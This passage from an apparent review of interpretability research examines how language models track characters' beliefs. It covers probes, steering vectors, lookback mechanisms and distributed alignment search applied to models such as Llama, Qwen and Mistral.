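| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from another story added at the end, such as "The water valve is closed" | Lower in every model |
| Time specification | "In the end," added before the statement | Generally lower |
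| Initial belief | A sentence before the swap says that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |

Bortoletto and colleagues plot the losses as curves but give no figures. The accuracy of the reality probes hardly fell, and the misleading statement reduced it only to about 95%. The researchers conclude that models represent an omniscient view robustly and other people's beliefs in a brittle way.

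The misleading variant is a harsh test because the probe reads the last token, which now belongs to the sentence about the water valve, while the label still concerns the milk. An assessment of the milk statement is of little use at that point, so the drop may show that the information is at other tokens. A probe at the end of the milk statement could check this.

The results for the other variants are harder to dismiss. Adding "In the end," lowered accuracy, even though it leaves Noor's belief unchanged and should remove an ambiguity, since she believes the oat statement at the start of every story. The initial-belief sentence probably helps because it repeats the oat statement almost word for word and so marks it as the original state, which is one of the two facts needed to work out what Noor believes at the end.

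### Steering without a probe

To steer the models, Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. They ran the model on each question $p$ twice, once followed by the right answer $c_p$ and once by the wrong answer $c_n$, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D}\left[a_\ell(p,c_p)-a_\ell(p,c_n)\right]$$

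Here $D$ is the set of questions and $a_\ell$ are the activations. They then added a multiple of $v_\ell$ at every position after the prompt. This method requires 80 vectors for Llama 2 70B, one per layer, while the head-by-head method that Zhu and colleagues used requires 5,120 probes.

They made the vectors from ordinary belief questions and also tried them on BigToM's other two tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly, first unsteered, then with steering of individual heads, then with contrastive activation addition:

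| Model | Belief | Action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44 / 44 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 |
| Llama 2 7B-chat | 55 / 57 / 57 | 37 / 37 / 53 | 55 / 57 / 57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35 / 35 / 66 | 37 / 46 / 55 | 33 / 42 / 59 |
| Llama 2 13B-chat | 47 / 59 / 91 | 38 / 47 / 54 | 31 / 48 / 87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 / 78 / 95 | 48 / 50 / 73 | 32 / 37 / 83 |
| Llama 2 70B-chat | 56 / 59 / 89 | 52 / 52 / 60 | 52 / 54 / 80 |
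| Pythia 12B | 44 / 54 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 55 | 44 / 54 / 54 |

The gains in the weakest models probably have nothing to do with belief. Without steering, Llama 2 7B and three of the Pythia models score exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three tasks. As in the earlier experiment, a model could produce this pattern by always picking the same answer letter. With contrastive activation addition, these models score between 54% and 56% on both together, close to the 56% they would get by always picking the other letter.

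A change of letter cannot explain the 91% result. In Llama 2 13B-chat, a single setting raised accuracy on true beliefs from 84% to 97% and on false beliefs from 56% to 94%. A push towards the original state of affairs would have raised accuracy on false beliefs but lowered it on true ones, as it seems to have done in Mistral. This vector must therefore do something else.

The vector may still strengthen something more general than belief tracking. It contrasts right answers with wrong ones, so it could strengthen whatever the model already uses to choose between options. In the four larger Llama 2 models, it also helped more with backward belief, which has the same question and answer options as the original task, than with actions, which have different ones. The comparison includes no random vector, and Bortoletto and colleagues report each score at the strength and layer that worked best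 for it. For Llama 2 7B, the 66% on true beliefs comes from layer 11 and the 71% on false beliefs from layer 31, so no single steered model achieved both.

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested the vectors on stories in which the event changes nothing, and report improvements in all twelve models. The accuracies before and after steering are identical to the true-belief accuracies for every model. Two different sets of questions are unlikely to give identical results, so the table may repeat the earlier ones by mistake. If the figures are right, steering may improve the models' answers generally, since these stories contain no change for the character to miss.

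### Whether the network uses what the probes read

The controls test whether the probes found real structure in the activations, but not whether the network relies on that structure when it answers. The steering results do not test this either, because the successful vectors were made without the probes. Steering individual heads does use directions found by probes, but it had a much smaller effect, adding 12 points to the belief score of Llama 2 13B-chat and nothing to that of Llama 2 70B.

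A more direct test would be to delete a probe's direction and check whether the answers get worse, but a network can hold the same information along several directions. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test necessity.

The probes are also limited by where in the text they read. Steele and colleagues find the early-reality, middle-belief pattern consistent with their account, in which a model stores a value such as "blue" separately from the choice between a character's view and reality. They say these probes cannot distinguish the two. In their experiments, models retrieved the value from the text when a question required it. Bortoletto and colleagues probed texts that end with a statement and contain no question, so a model that works out Noor's belief only when needed might not have done so by the token they read.

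## How a model works out what each character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that three large open-weight models work out a character's belief largely when they are asked about it. The researchers proposed a procedure the models might follow, then swapped activations between runs to check whether and where each step took place.

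### The stories and the models

The stories come from CausalToM, a collection that Prakash and colleagues built for the purpose. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The model must then answer what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup.

Instructions before the story tell the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that it should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. The right answer is therefore "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup and "unknown" for her belief about the bottle. Some versions add two sentences about who can observe whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe Bob's.

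BigToM was unsuitable for most of the experiments because an interchange intervention needs pairs of texts that differ in one controlled respect. In one BigToM story, somebody opens a gate and the released water causes a flood, so the flood no longer makes sense if the gate stays shut. In CausalToM, the experimenter can change the names, containers and contents independently.

Many models find even these stories hard. Prakash and colleagues chose three instruction-tuned models that scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences:

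| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88% | 97% |

The smaller Qwen2.5-7B, also instruction-tuned, scored 95% without the extra sentences but only 72% with them. Each experiment uses 80 samples that the model answers correctly, so the results describe how a model reaches right answers but give little evidence about why it sometimes fails. The most detailed results are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

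### What a lookback is

When a model processes the word "coffee", the question has not appeared yet, and it could be about Carla, Bob, the cup or the bottle. The model labels the information and fetches it later, which takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback.

In a lookback, the network computes a piece of reference information, called the source, early in the text and copies it to two tokens. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the payload, which is the information the network may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the network needs the payload. The network retrieves the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a numbered ticket.

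Attention does the matching. The weight that a head at token $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors they produce. If $r_t$ contains a pointer and $r_s$ the matching address, the product in the numerator is large and the head attends to $s$. It then adds

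$$W_O\sum_s \alpha_{t\to s}\,W_V r_s$$

to the stream at $t$, which brings the payload across. The pointer and address need not be identical. They only have to line up after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have transformed them.

### From Carla and the cup to "coffee"

The numbers on the tickets are ordering IDs, which Dai, Heinzerling and Inui described in 2024. An ordering ID records whether something is the first or second of its kind in the text, whatever its name. In the story, Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first state, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second of their kind.

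Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network answers it with two lookbacks.

By the time of the binding lookback, the network has already copied the IDs of each character and container to the token for the drink. The "coffee" token carries "second character, second object" as an address and "second state" as a payload, and the "beer" token carries the corresponding first IDs. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network copies their IDs through those words to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". There the IDs act as a pointer that matches the address at "coffee", so attention brings back the payload, "second state". The colon token now holds the position of the answer, but not yet the word "coffee".

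In the answer lookback, "second state" becomes the pointer. The "coffee" token also carries "second state" as an address, this time with the word itself as the payload. Because the pointer and address match, the model copies the word to the colon token and writes "coffee".

For Carla and the bottle, the pointer would be "second character, first object", which matches neither drink. The right answer is then "unknown", but the pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues give has no step that produces it, so their account of how a model finds a character's belief leaves open how it recognises that the character has none.

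### An answer that is right in neither story

The strongest evidence for the procedure comes from a swap at the colon. The slides *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash and colleagues, give the full text of the two stories used. The original is the one above, where the answer is "coffee". In the other, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but the answer is "tea".

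The researchers ran the original story but overwrote the activations at the colon with those from the tea story. If the colon held a word at that layer, the model should answer "tea". If it held a position, the model should answer "beer". Tea is the first drink mentioned in the tea story, so the overwrite would copy "first state" into the original run, where the first drink is beer.

When Prakash and colleagues swapped the activations at a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently output "beer". When they swapped them after layer 56, it output the answer from the other story, such as "tea", in all 80 cases. The model evidently replaces the position with the word between layers 52 and 56.

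The "tea" result is unsurprising, since the colon has to hold the answer before the model can write it. "Beer" is much more informative because it is wrong in both runs. Carla and the cup appear in both stories, so if the colon had held information for finding Carla's name or the cup, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The copied information must therefore include something about order.

Beer is also the only other drink in the original story, so the model might have answered "beer" even if the swap had merely damaged the pointer. The consistency of the effect makes this unlikely. Prakash and colleagues also repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, so that a damaged pointer could lead to either of two wrong drinks. They report the same mechanism.

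It is less clear what the position counts. In the two-character stories, the first character always fills the first container with the first drink, so "first state", "first character" and "first event" all lead to beer. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separated some of these possibilities using facts that involve no beliefs. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about such a person, the activations in each of three smaller models were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of cases. The ordering IDs at the colon may therefore number events or statements, and the network may not number characters, objects and states separately there.

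Prakash and colleagues also repeated their swaps on a low-rank subspace. They collected activations from 500 samples, found the main directions in them, and trained a mask that kept only the directions needed to produce the expected answer. With $h_o$ and $h_c$ as the activations from the original and the other run, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)h_o,$$

where $W$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen directions and $I - W$ keeps the rest. Swapping this part alone also produced "beer" in the same layers. The training rewarded directions that produced that answer, so a check on 80 further samples matters here. It guards against overfitting, though it cannot fully establish that the network normally uses exactly those directions.

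### Testing the binding step

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reran the Bob and Carla story with its two action sentences swapped, so "beer" and "coffee" exchanged positions but kept their owners and containers. They then copied each drink's activations from this run to the same word in the original run. The words stayed the same, so any effect had to come from the information attached to them.

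The "beer" token now carried the address "second character, second object". That address matched the pointer from the question about Carla and the cup, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38. In earlier layers, the tokens for the drinks held the words but not yet the IDs, and the swap did not produce this change.

The end of this range is harder to explain. The swapped tokens also carry the addresses for the answer lookback, which happens only after layer 52. If those addresses were stored only at the drinks, the swap should still produce "beer" at layer 45, because the colon would point to the second state and "beer" would carry that label. The narrower range suggests that some of the information the answer lookback uses is stored elsewhere, or that the two lookbacks are less separate than the procedure implies.

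The researchers also swapped the IDs earlier, at the characters and containers themselves. If Carla and the cup become "first", the pointer and the address both change but still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it generally did. The researchers then held the activations at the drinks fixed, which left the old addresses in place. The changed pointer now matched the address at "beer", and the answer flipped for swaps between layers 20 and 34. Together, these results are good evidence for a matching step, because the same swap affects the answer only when it changes just one side of the match.

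All of these tests ask about a container that the character filled, so a model could pass them by using the container alone. Another test shows that at least part of the mechanism does use the character. It takes a question whose answer is "unknown", such as what Carla believes the bottle contains, and swaps only the IDs of the two characters. The character part of the pointer becomes "first character", so both parts now match the "beer" token, and the model answers "beer" instead of "unknown".

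For Llama-3-70B, the results put the steps in these places:

| Information | Where the swaps locate it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the characters and containers | Their own tokens in the story | 20–34 |
| IDs that bind character, container and drink | The token for the drink | 33–38 |
| Position of the answer | The final token | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | The final token | After 56 |

### When one character can see the other

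In the versions with visibility sentences, a character can also have a belief about a container that someone else filled. In one example from the slides, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. If Karen could see Max, the answer would be "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose that the network handles this with a third lookback. The network creates a visibility ID at the sentence that describes who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, information about the observed character reaches the question, and the binding and answer lookbacks can then find what that character did.

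To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which Carla can observe Bob, and copied them into the story about Karen and Max. They did so in three ways:

| Tokens swapped | Layers at which the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

The first row shows the most informative result. Copying the visibility sentences from Carla's story gave Karen a belief about the coffee in her own story, even though Carla's story is about tea and water and does not mention coffee. The copy carried over information about who could see whom, and the network combined it with the events in Karen's story.

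Between layers 24 and 31, neither partial swap works. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between pointer and address, since each partial swap replaces only one of them. A simpler process could produce the same gap. If the network moved visibility information to the question gradually over these layers, a swap at either end would catch only some of it, while a swap at both ends would catch it all. Swapping both replaces nearly everything after the story, so its success doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

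The contents of the payload are also uncertain. The researchers blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connection one layer at a time. Blocking attention to either the sentence about what the observed character did or the other visibility sentence made the swap less successful. Up to about layer 15, this was probably because the second visibility sentence could not obtain the characters' IDs. But the effect persisted in later layers, most clearly when attention to both sentences was blocked. The researchers infer that the second visibility sentence also gathers other information it needs, and suggest that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID.

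They describe this as speculation, and Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, also consider the payload only partly identified. With only two characters, a payload meaning "Karen knows what Max did" gives the same answers as one meaning "Karen knows everything". Adding a third character whom Karen could not see would distinguish these two meanings. But when Prakash and colleagues extended the stories to three characters, none of their models could answer the visibility questions consistently, so they did not attempt the test.

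### Other models and stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the swaps on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B and found the same sequence of steps. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama-3-70B, since it appears in two model families and across a wide range of sizes. They swapped only whole activation vectors in these two models because they lacked the computing power to do more, so the evidence that the information sits in a small subspace comes from Llama-3-70B alone.

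The researchers also tried some of the experiments on BigToM, again with Llama-3-70B. In one, the answer to the original question was "almond milk", the second of the two states in the story. They replaced the final-token activations with those from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state. When they did this at layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in the original story. After layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot". Both ranges are close to those in CausalToM.

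This extends the beer test to more natural stories, including ones in which the protagonist is mistaken. But BigToM normally mentions the original state before the changed one, so the pointer might mean "the original state" instead of "the first state". The same ambiguity affected steering in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

The visibility results were also similar. Up to layer 17, swapping the sentence about whether the protagonist noticed the change made the model answer with the other state. Swapping the question had the same effect after layer 26, and swapping both worked at every layer. Prakash and colleagues call all the BigToM evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment with these stories.

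The model seemed to follow similar steps in CausalToM and BigToM, but different subspaces carried the information in each, and those for the position of the answer differed significantly. This matters for anyone hoping to build a general belief detector, because a tool fitted to CausalToM's restaurant stories might find nothing useful in BigToM's story about Noor.

### Belief as a case of ordinary binding

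Together, these results suggest that the network works out what Carla believes only when it reaches a question about it. While reading the story, it records who did what to which container and who could see whom, and it then combines these records to answer the question.

Models seem to treat plain facts about the world in the same way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last word of an incomplete sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the". The probes identified which of the mentioned objects were in that box with almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other probes, trained to locate each object among all the boxes, stayed below 30%, compared with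 about 12% for guessing. The model had the information it needed about the box in question but had not kept track of all seven.

Models also use largely the same mechanism for tasks that don't involve beliefs. Zhou gave models lists of four facts about who eats what, and measured how activations changed when the question moved from the first fact to the second. In a new list that began "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", adding the average change to the activations for a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Across all pairs of positions, adding the corresponding change selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never did. The models therefore find the answer by its position in these lists too. Steele and colleagues point out that in the belief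 stories, the believer is simply part of the information that specifies where to find the answer.

So Carla's belief about the cup may have no special place in the network. In these experiments, the only part particular to belief is the visibility condition, which determines which events count for her. Even that may be a general way of handling conditions, and the experiments can't rule this out because they include no comparable condition unrelated to minds.

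Models don't always retrieve information by position alone. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups, each pairing, for example, a person with something they love. Position alone determined the answer near the start and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One finds the answer through the item named in the question, as when "Ann" leads to whatever appears beside her name. The other follows a direct pointer to the answer. In a novel with 20 characters, then, a model may find Carla's beliefs partly through her name.

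A model's design also affects which mechanism it uses. Most models studied so far apply rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position, in every attention layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared 13 such models with nine newer ones that vary the encoding from layer to layer, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Retrieval by position was the most common mechanism in all 13 older models and in none of the newer ones. Prakash and colleagues studied only the older type.

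However, Enouen and Galhotra used 20 items per text, and the balance may be different in short stories. Although Gemma-3-4B is one of the newer type of models, it responded to changes of position in Zhou's lists of four facts more often than the older-type Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure that Prakash and colleagues found may therefore still apply to newer models when they have only two characters to tell apart.

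### Characters who are never mistaken

No character in CausalToM has a false belief. Each container is filled with one drink that never changes, and a character either knows what it is or has no belief about it. So whenever the correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is a drink, "What is in the cup?" has the same answer. The main experiments don't include the second question, and they cannot show how a model keeps a character's beliefs separate from the facts of the story when the two conflict.

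The BigToM experiments do include mistaken characters, but they also use only questions about beliefs. They show that changing what the protagonist noticed can switch the model's answer between the old state and the new one. They don't show whether the model would use the same mechanism to report the new state as a fact.

False-belief stories also depend on something changing, and models may handle changes less reliably than static facts. Tang and colleagues found that when a text describes an object being removed from a box, the network marks the object with a tag that suppresses it as an answer everywhere, which causes predictable errors. If Carla emptied the bottle while Bob was away, such a tag could also suppress "beer" as the answer to what Bob thinks is in it, an error the restaurant stories would not reveal.

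To separate the two views, researchers have to give the same object a believed value and a real one, and ask the model about each. Steele and colleagues did this. According to them, the lookback writes the inferred belief into a value slot that the model also uses for facts.

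## How a question selects the character's belief or reality

Steele and colleagues used a short text in which a cup's believed and real colours differ: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then asked for the colour in three ways. The correct completion is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is", while a bare "The cup is" could take either. The text is the only source for the cup's colour, so knowledge learned in training doesn't help with any of these prompts.

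The text before the question stays the same, so a model that answers the first two questions correctly must use the question to choose between two colours it has already read. Steele and colleagues conclude that this involves a value slot, which holds the colour, and a separate router at the end of the question, which selects whose colour the model reports. Both are low-rank subspaces of about eight directions in the activations, not distinct components of the network.

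### Ruling out recency and copying

A model can get half of these questions right by repeating the last colour it read. Steele and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the clauses and compared accuracy between the two orders. A large gap means the model is relying on position, even if its average accuracy seems acceptable.

The other shortcut is copying, since a model can simply repeat the colour if the text mentions only one. On a test of nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%. Most of the tests therefore use two colours. The exception is the test of a plain stated belief ("Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is"), which uses only one.

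Some beliefs must be inferred because the text doesn't state them. In one task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or second. Pythia-2.8b's accuracy halved when that painter went first, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order. Qwen is the only family tested at both sizes, so the change can't be seen within the others.

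Part of that change comes from prompting. After four worked examples, the 3B model also reached 87% on the visibility task, this time regardless of order. Similar examples did not help it when a cup's believed colour differed from its real colour, because it picked up a strategy that depended on clause order. The 7B base model reached 95% on that task. In these tests, the 3B model could work out what Carol saw but could not reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact.

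### Distributed alignment search

Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the slot and the router. DAS is an interchange intervention in which training determines what to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to larger language models.

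Suppose the model has read that Anna believes the cup is blue, and is about to answer "blue". A second text, the donor, says red instead. DAS looks for a small set of directions such that copying only their contents from the donor changes the answer to "red". The swap has the same form as the low-rank one by Prakash and colleagues, with $PP^\top$ in place of $W$. The columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. Training adjusts $P$ to make the desired answer $y$ more likely, typically by minimising

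$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum \log p(y \mid h_{\text{new}})$$

over many pairs of texts, where $h_{\text{new}}$ holds the activations after the swap. The network's own parameters stay fixed. Prakash and colleagues selected from the main directions of variation in the activations, whereas DAS can settle on any directions at all.

The search picks a subspace for its effect on the training texts, so finding an effect there means little. Steele and colleagues therefore tested each subspace on new combinations of names, objects and colours, and compared it with random subspaces. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a subspace represents the intended concept. In the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another turned out to break down into representations of the words' identities.

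### One slot for beliefs and facts

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind. In the base models, the subspaces had between 74% and 97% of their usual effect when swapped this way. Instruction tuning made the results less symmetrical in Qwen2.5-7B. The stated-belief subspace had only 47% of its usual effect when applied to inferred beliefs, while the inferred-belief subspace had 89% when applied to stated ones. OLMo 2 showed no such imbalance.

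The two subspaces partly overlap along roughly three directions, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions. Their other directions hardly overlap.

An inferred belief needs an extra step before its value reaches the slot. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in at least 98.5% of cases in each of three models. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. They take this to mean that a lookback works out the inferred belief and writes it into the slot, while a stated belief goes in directly. But this experiment changes only the text, so it doesn't locate the step inside the network.

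The texts with stated beliefs mention a single colour, so the subspace trained on them may represent only "the colour to repeat". Such a subspace would also work for inferred beliefs, since the answer is again a colour from the text.

The comparison between belief and reality points the same way. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to change the answer about Anna's belief, then applied it to the question about the real colour, and also did the reverse. The base models needed a few worked examples before they could answer both questions reliably:

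| Model | Correct about belief | Correct about reality | Effect on the other answer, as a share of the subspace's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 87% |

A random subspace achieved about 3%. The result also held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, and with materials instead of colours in the 14B model. The 14B results are more dependable because all five samples of texts met the required accuracy on both questions, compared with only one of five at 7B.

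What we can infer about the slot from this depends on where the slot is. The paper's methods section places the swap at "the answer token", but the later analysis places it at "the value token", which appears to be the word that names the colour in the story. If so, "blue" and "red" each have their own position in the text, and the slot at each position needs to record only which colour is named there.

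The transfer shows that the model encodes believed and real colours in the same format, but it doesn't show whether another part of the activations at that word marks the colour as believed or real. The training pairs for the belief question would not have led the search to such a label, because both texts in a pair concern a belief and differ only in colour.

### What a probe finds at the same word

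In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations at each colour word encode whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two apart, and it was right every time at every layer from 1 to 28. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance.

Used alone, the probe would therefore suggest that the model separates belief from reality at this word, while the DAS swap would suggest that it does not. The probe's perfect score shows that the information is present, but the subspace that controls the colour in the answer works equally well for both, so it does not select between them.

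The probe's task may also have been easy, because the words "believes" and "in reality" come shortly before the colour and a single layer of attention is enough to move information about them to the colour's position. This would explain why the probe already succeeds at layer 1.

The model may still use the label in a lookback, where a pointer at the question has to match an address at the right colour word. "This is Anna's belief" would be a natural part of that address. One could test this by swapping only the directions the probe reads and checking whether the model then answers "red" about Anna, but Steele and colleagues don't report that experiment. They suggest that the router may correspond to the pointer, and say that confirming this would require intervening on how attention computes the match.

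### The router at the question

For the router, Steele and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the question and changed the donor. The donor is now a separate text about a different object in a different colour, for example one in which Anna believes that a bowl is green. Suppose the model would normally answer "red", the cup's real colour. The possible answers after the swap mean different things:

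| Answer after the swap | What the swapped part carried |
|---|---|
| Red | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Green | The donor's colour |
| Blue | The choice of belief over reality |

"Blue" does not appear in the donor, so the swapped part cannot contain it. The model must have taken the word from its own text, as it would if the question had been about Anna. The colours have to differ to distinguish a router from a slot here, because with a blue bowl the second and third outcomes would look the same.

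The swap made the models answer with the believed colour in 100% of cases. A donor about reality changed their answers about belief to the real colour just as reliably. The models never answered with the donor's colour. Both results held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2, with 90 test items per model.

One might expect a single dial with belief at one end and reality at the other. In that case, the subspace trained to switch the answer to belief should also be able to switch it to reality, given a suitable donor. Steele and colleagues measured this as

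$$\text{cross-effect} = \frac{E_{\text{wrong}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $E$ is the rate at which a subspace produces a given switch. $E_{\text{own}}$ is for the subspace trained on that switch, and $E_{\text{wrong}}$ for the one trained on the opposite switch. The larger of the two cross-effects was 16% in Qwen2.5-14B, 1% in OLMo 2 and zero in Mistral. Elsewhere the paper gives maxima of 20% and 28% for other Qwen models, still under the limit of 30% that the researchers fixed before they tested Mistral and OLMo 2. The two subspaces are also nearly at right angles.

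The router does not depend on the word "believes". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on that wording also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

Another control tested whether the swapped part carries only "use the belief". If it does, copying it into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but in Qwen this disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. The swapped part in Qwen therefore probably carries something besides the choice between belief and reality. Only three of five training runs on Qwen2.5-7B met a stricter standard that includes this control. In Mistral, the control is uninformative because 66.7% of answers survived the swap, but 63.3% also survived a swap of a random subspace.

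### Removing the router

A swap shows what a subspace can do with contents from another text, and the network might not normally use it that way. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the router's directions from an ordinary run, replacing $h$ with $h - PP^\top h$ and copying nothing in:

| Model | Correct about belief, before → after | Correct about reality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
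| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing either a random subspace of the same size or a router trained for the wrong position changed OLMo 2's results by less than one point and Qwen's only slightly. The answers therefore depend much more on these directions than on others.

The model gave the real colour without the belief router and the believed colour without the reality router, rather than answering at random. So reality isn't simply the default when nothing selects a belief.

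Setting the router's contents to zero may not be neutral, however. If questions about belief normally have a value of 10 along some direction and questions about reality a value of 4, then zero is even further from the belief value than 4 is, so setting the contents to zero would push the answer towards reality. Replacing the contents with their average over both kinds of question would be a more neutral test.

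### The default to reality

When the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality ("The cup is"), the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. Most English speakers would do the same, so this alone is not evidence of a bias.

Questions about nested beliefs are more revealing because the real colour is the wrong answer. In one text, Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. Asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, base models with up to 32 billion parameters tended to answer red. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before instruction tuning and 94% after. A prompt that led the base model through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it raised its score to nearly 100%. The base model could evidently combine the two steps when prompted to, but without that prompt it usually answered with the real colour.

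Nested belief questions seem to use the same slot as simple ones but a different router. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a slot trained on simple beliefs had 90% of its effect on nested ones, and a slot trained on nested beliefs had its full effect on simple ones. In the base Qwen2.5-14B, the router for each level had no effect on answers at the other level. Each finding comes from one model, and Steele and colleagues treat both as preliminary.

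### Fiction, the past and hypotheticals

In the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues tested whether any of this is specific to belief. They gave an object one value in reality and another in a different context, such as a painting, a dream, the past, a hypothetical or a belief. For example, a flower might be red in reality and purple in a painting. When the text later mentioned the object neutrally, the model normally used the real value.

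They trained a subspace to bring out the alternative value in one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect within the original kind of context, the transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. All three models passed the 0.7 threshold they had set for calling this one mechanism, but Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B passed it only narrowly. A subspace trained on the past also brought out values from the future, a context not used in its training, in 81% to 90% of cases, and belief did not behave differently from the other contexts.

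In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a learned direction worked much better than swapping one computed from the average difference between contexts. The computed direction brought out the alternative value 58.3% of the time, the same rate as a random direction. One learned direction brought it out 88.3% of the time, and four did so 100% of the time. A researcher who tried only the computed direction might have concluded that no such mechanism exists. The random-direction result also shows that this kind of swap can succeed more than half the time with directions that mean nothing.

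Belief shares a router with fiction and the past but not with reality. These two results are consistent because they concern different choices. The companion paper's tests of transfer between contexts measure only moves towards the alternative value, so the shared subspace could simply encode "use the alternative". The reality router moves the answer back to the actual value, and it could use different directions without contradicting those tests.

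More routers appear when a text combines contexts. Steele and colleagues found that the router for a belief about the past is nearly at right angles to the router for a present belief, although both use the same slot. They have not established whether a painting of the cup and a belief about the cup would also have separate routers if both appeared in one text, so the "belief router" may be a router for anything the text marks as not real.

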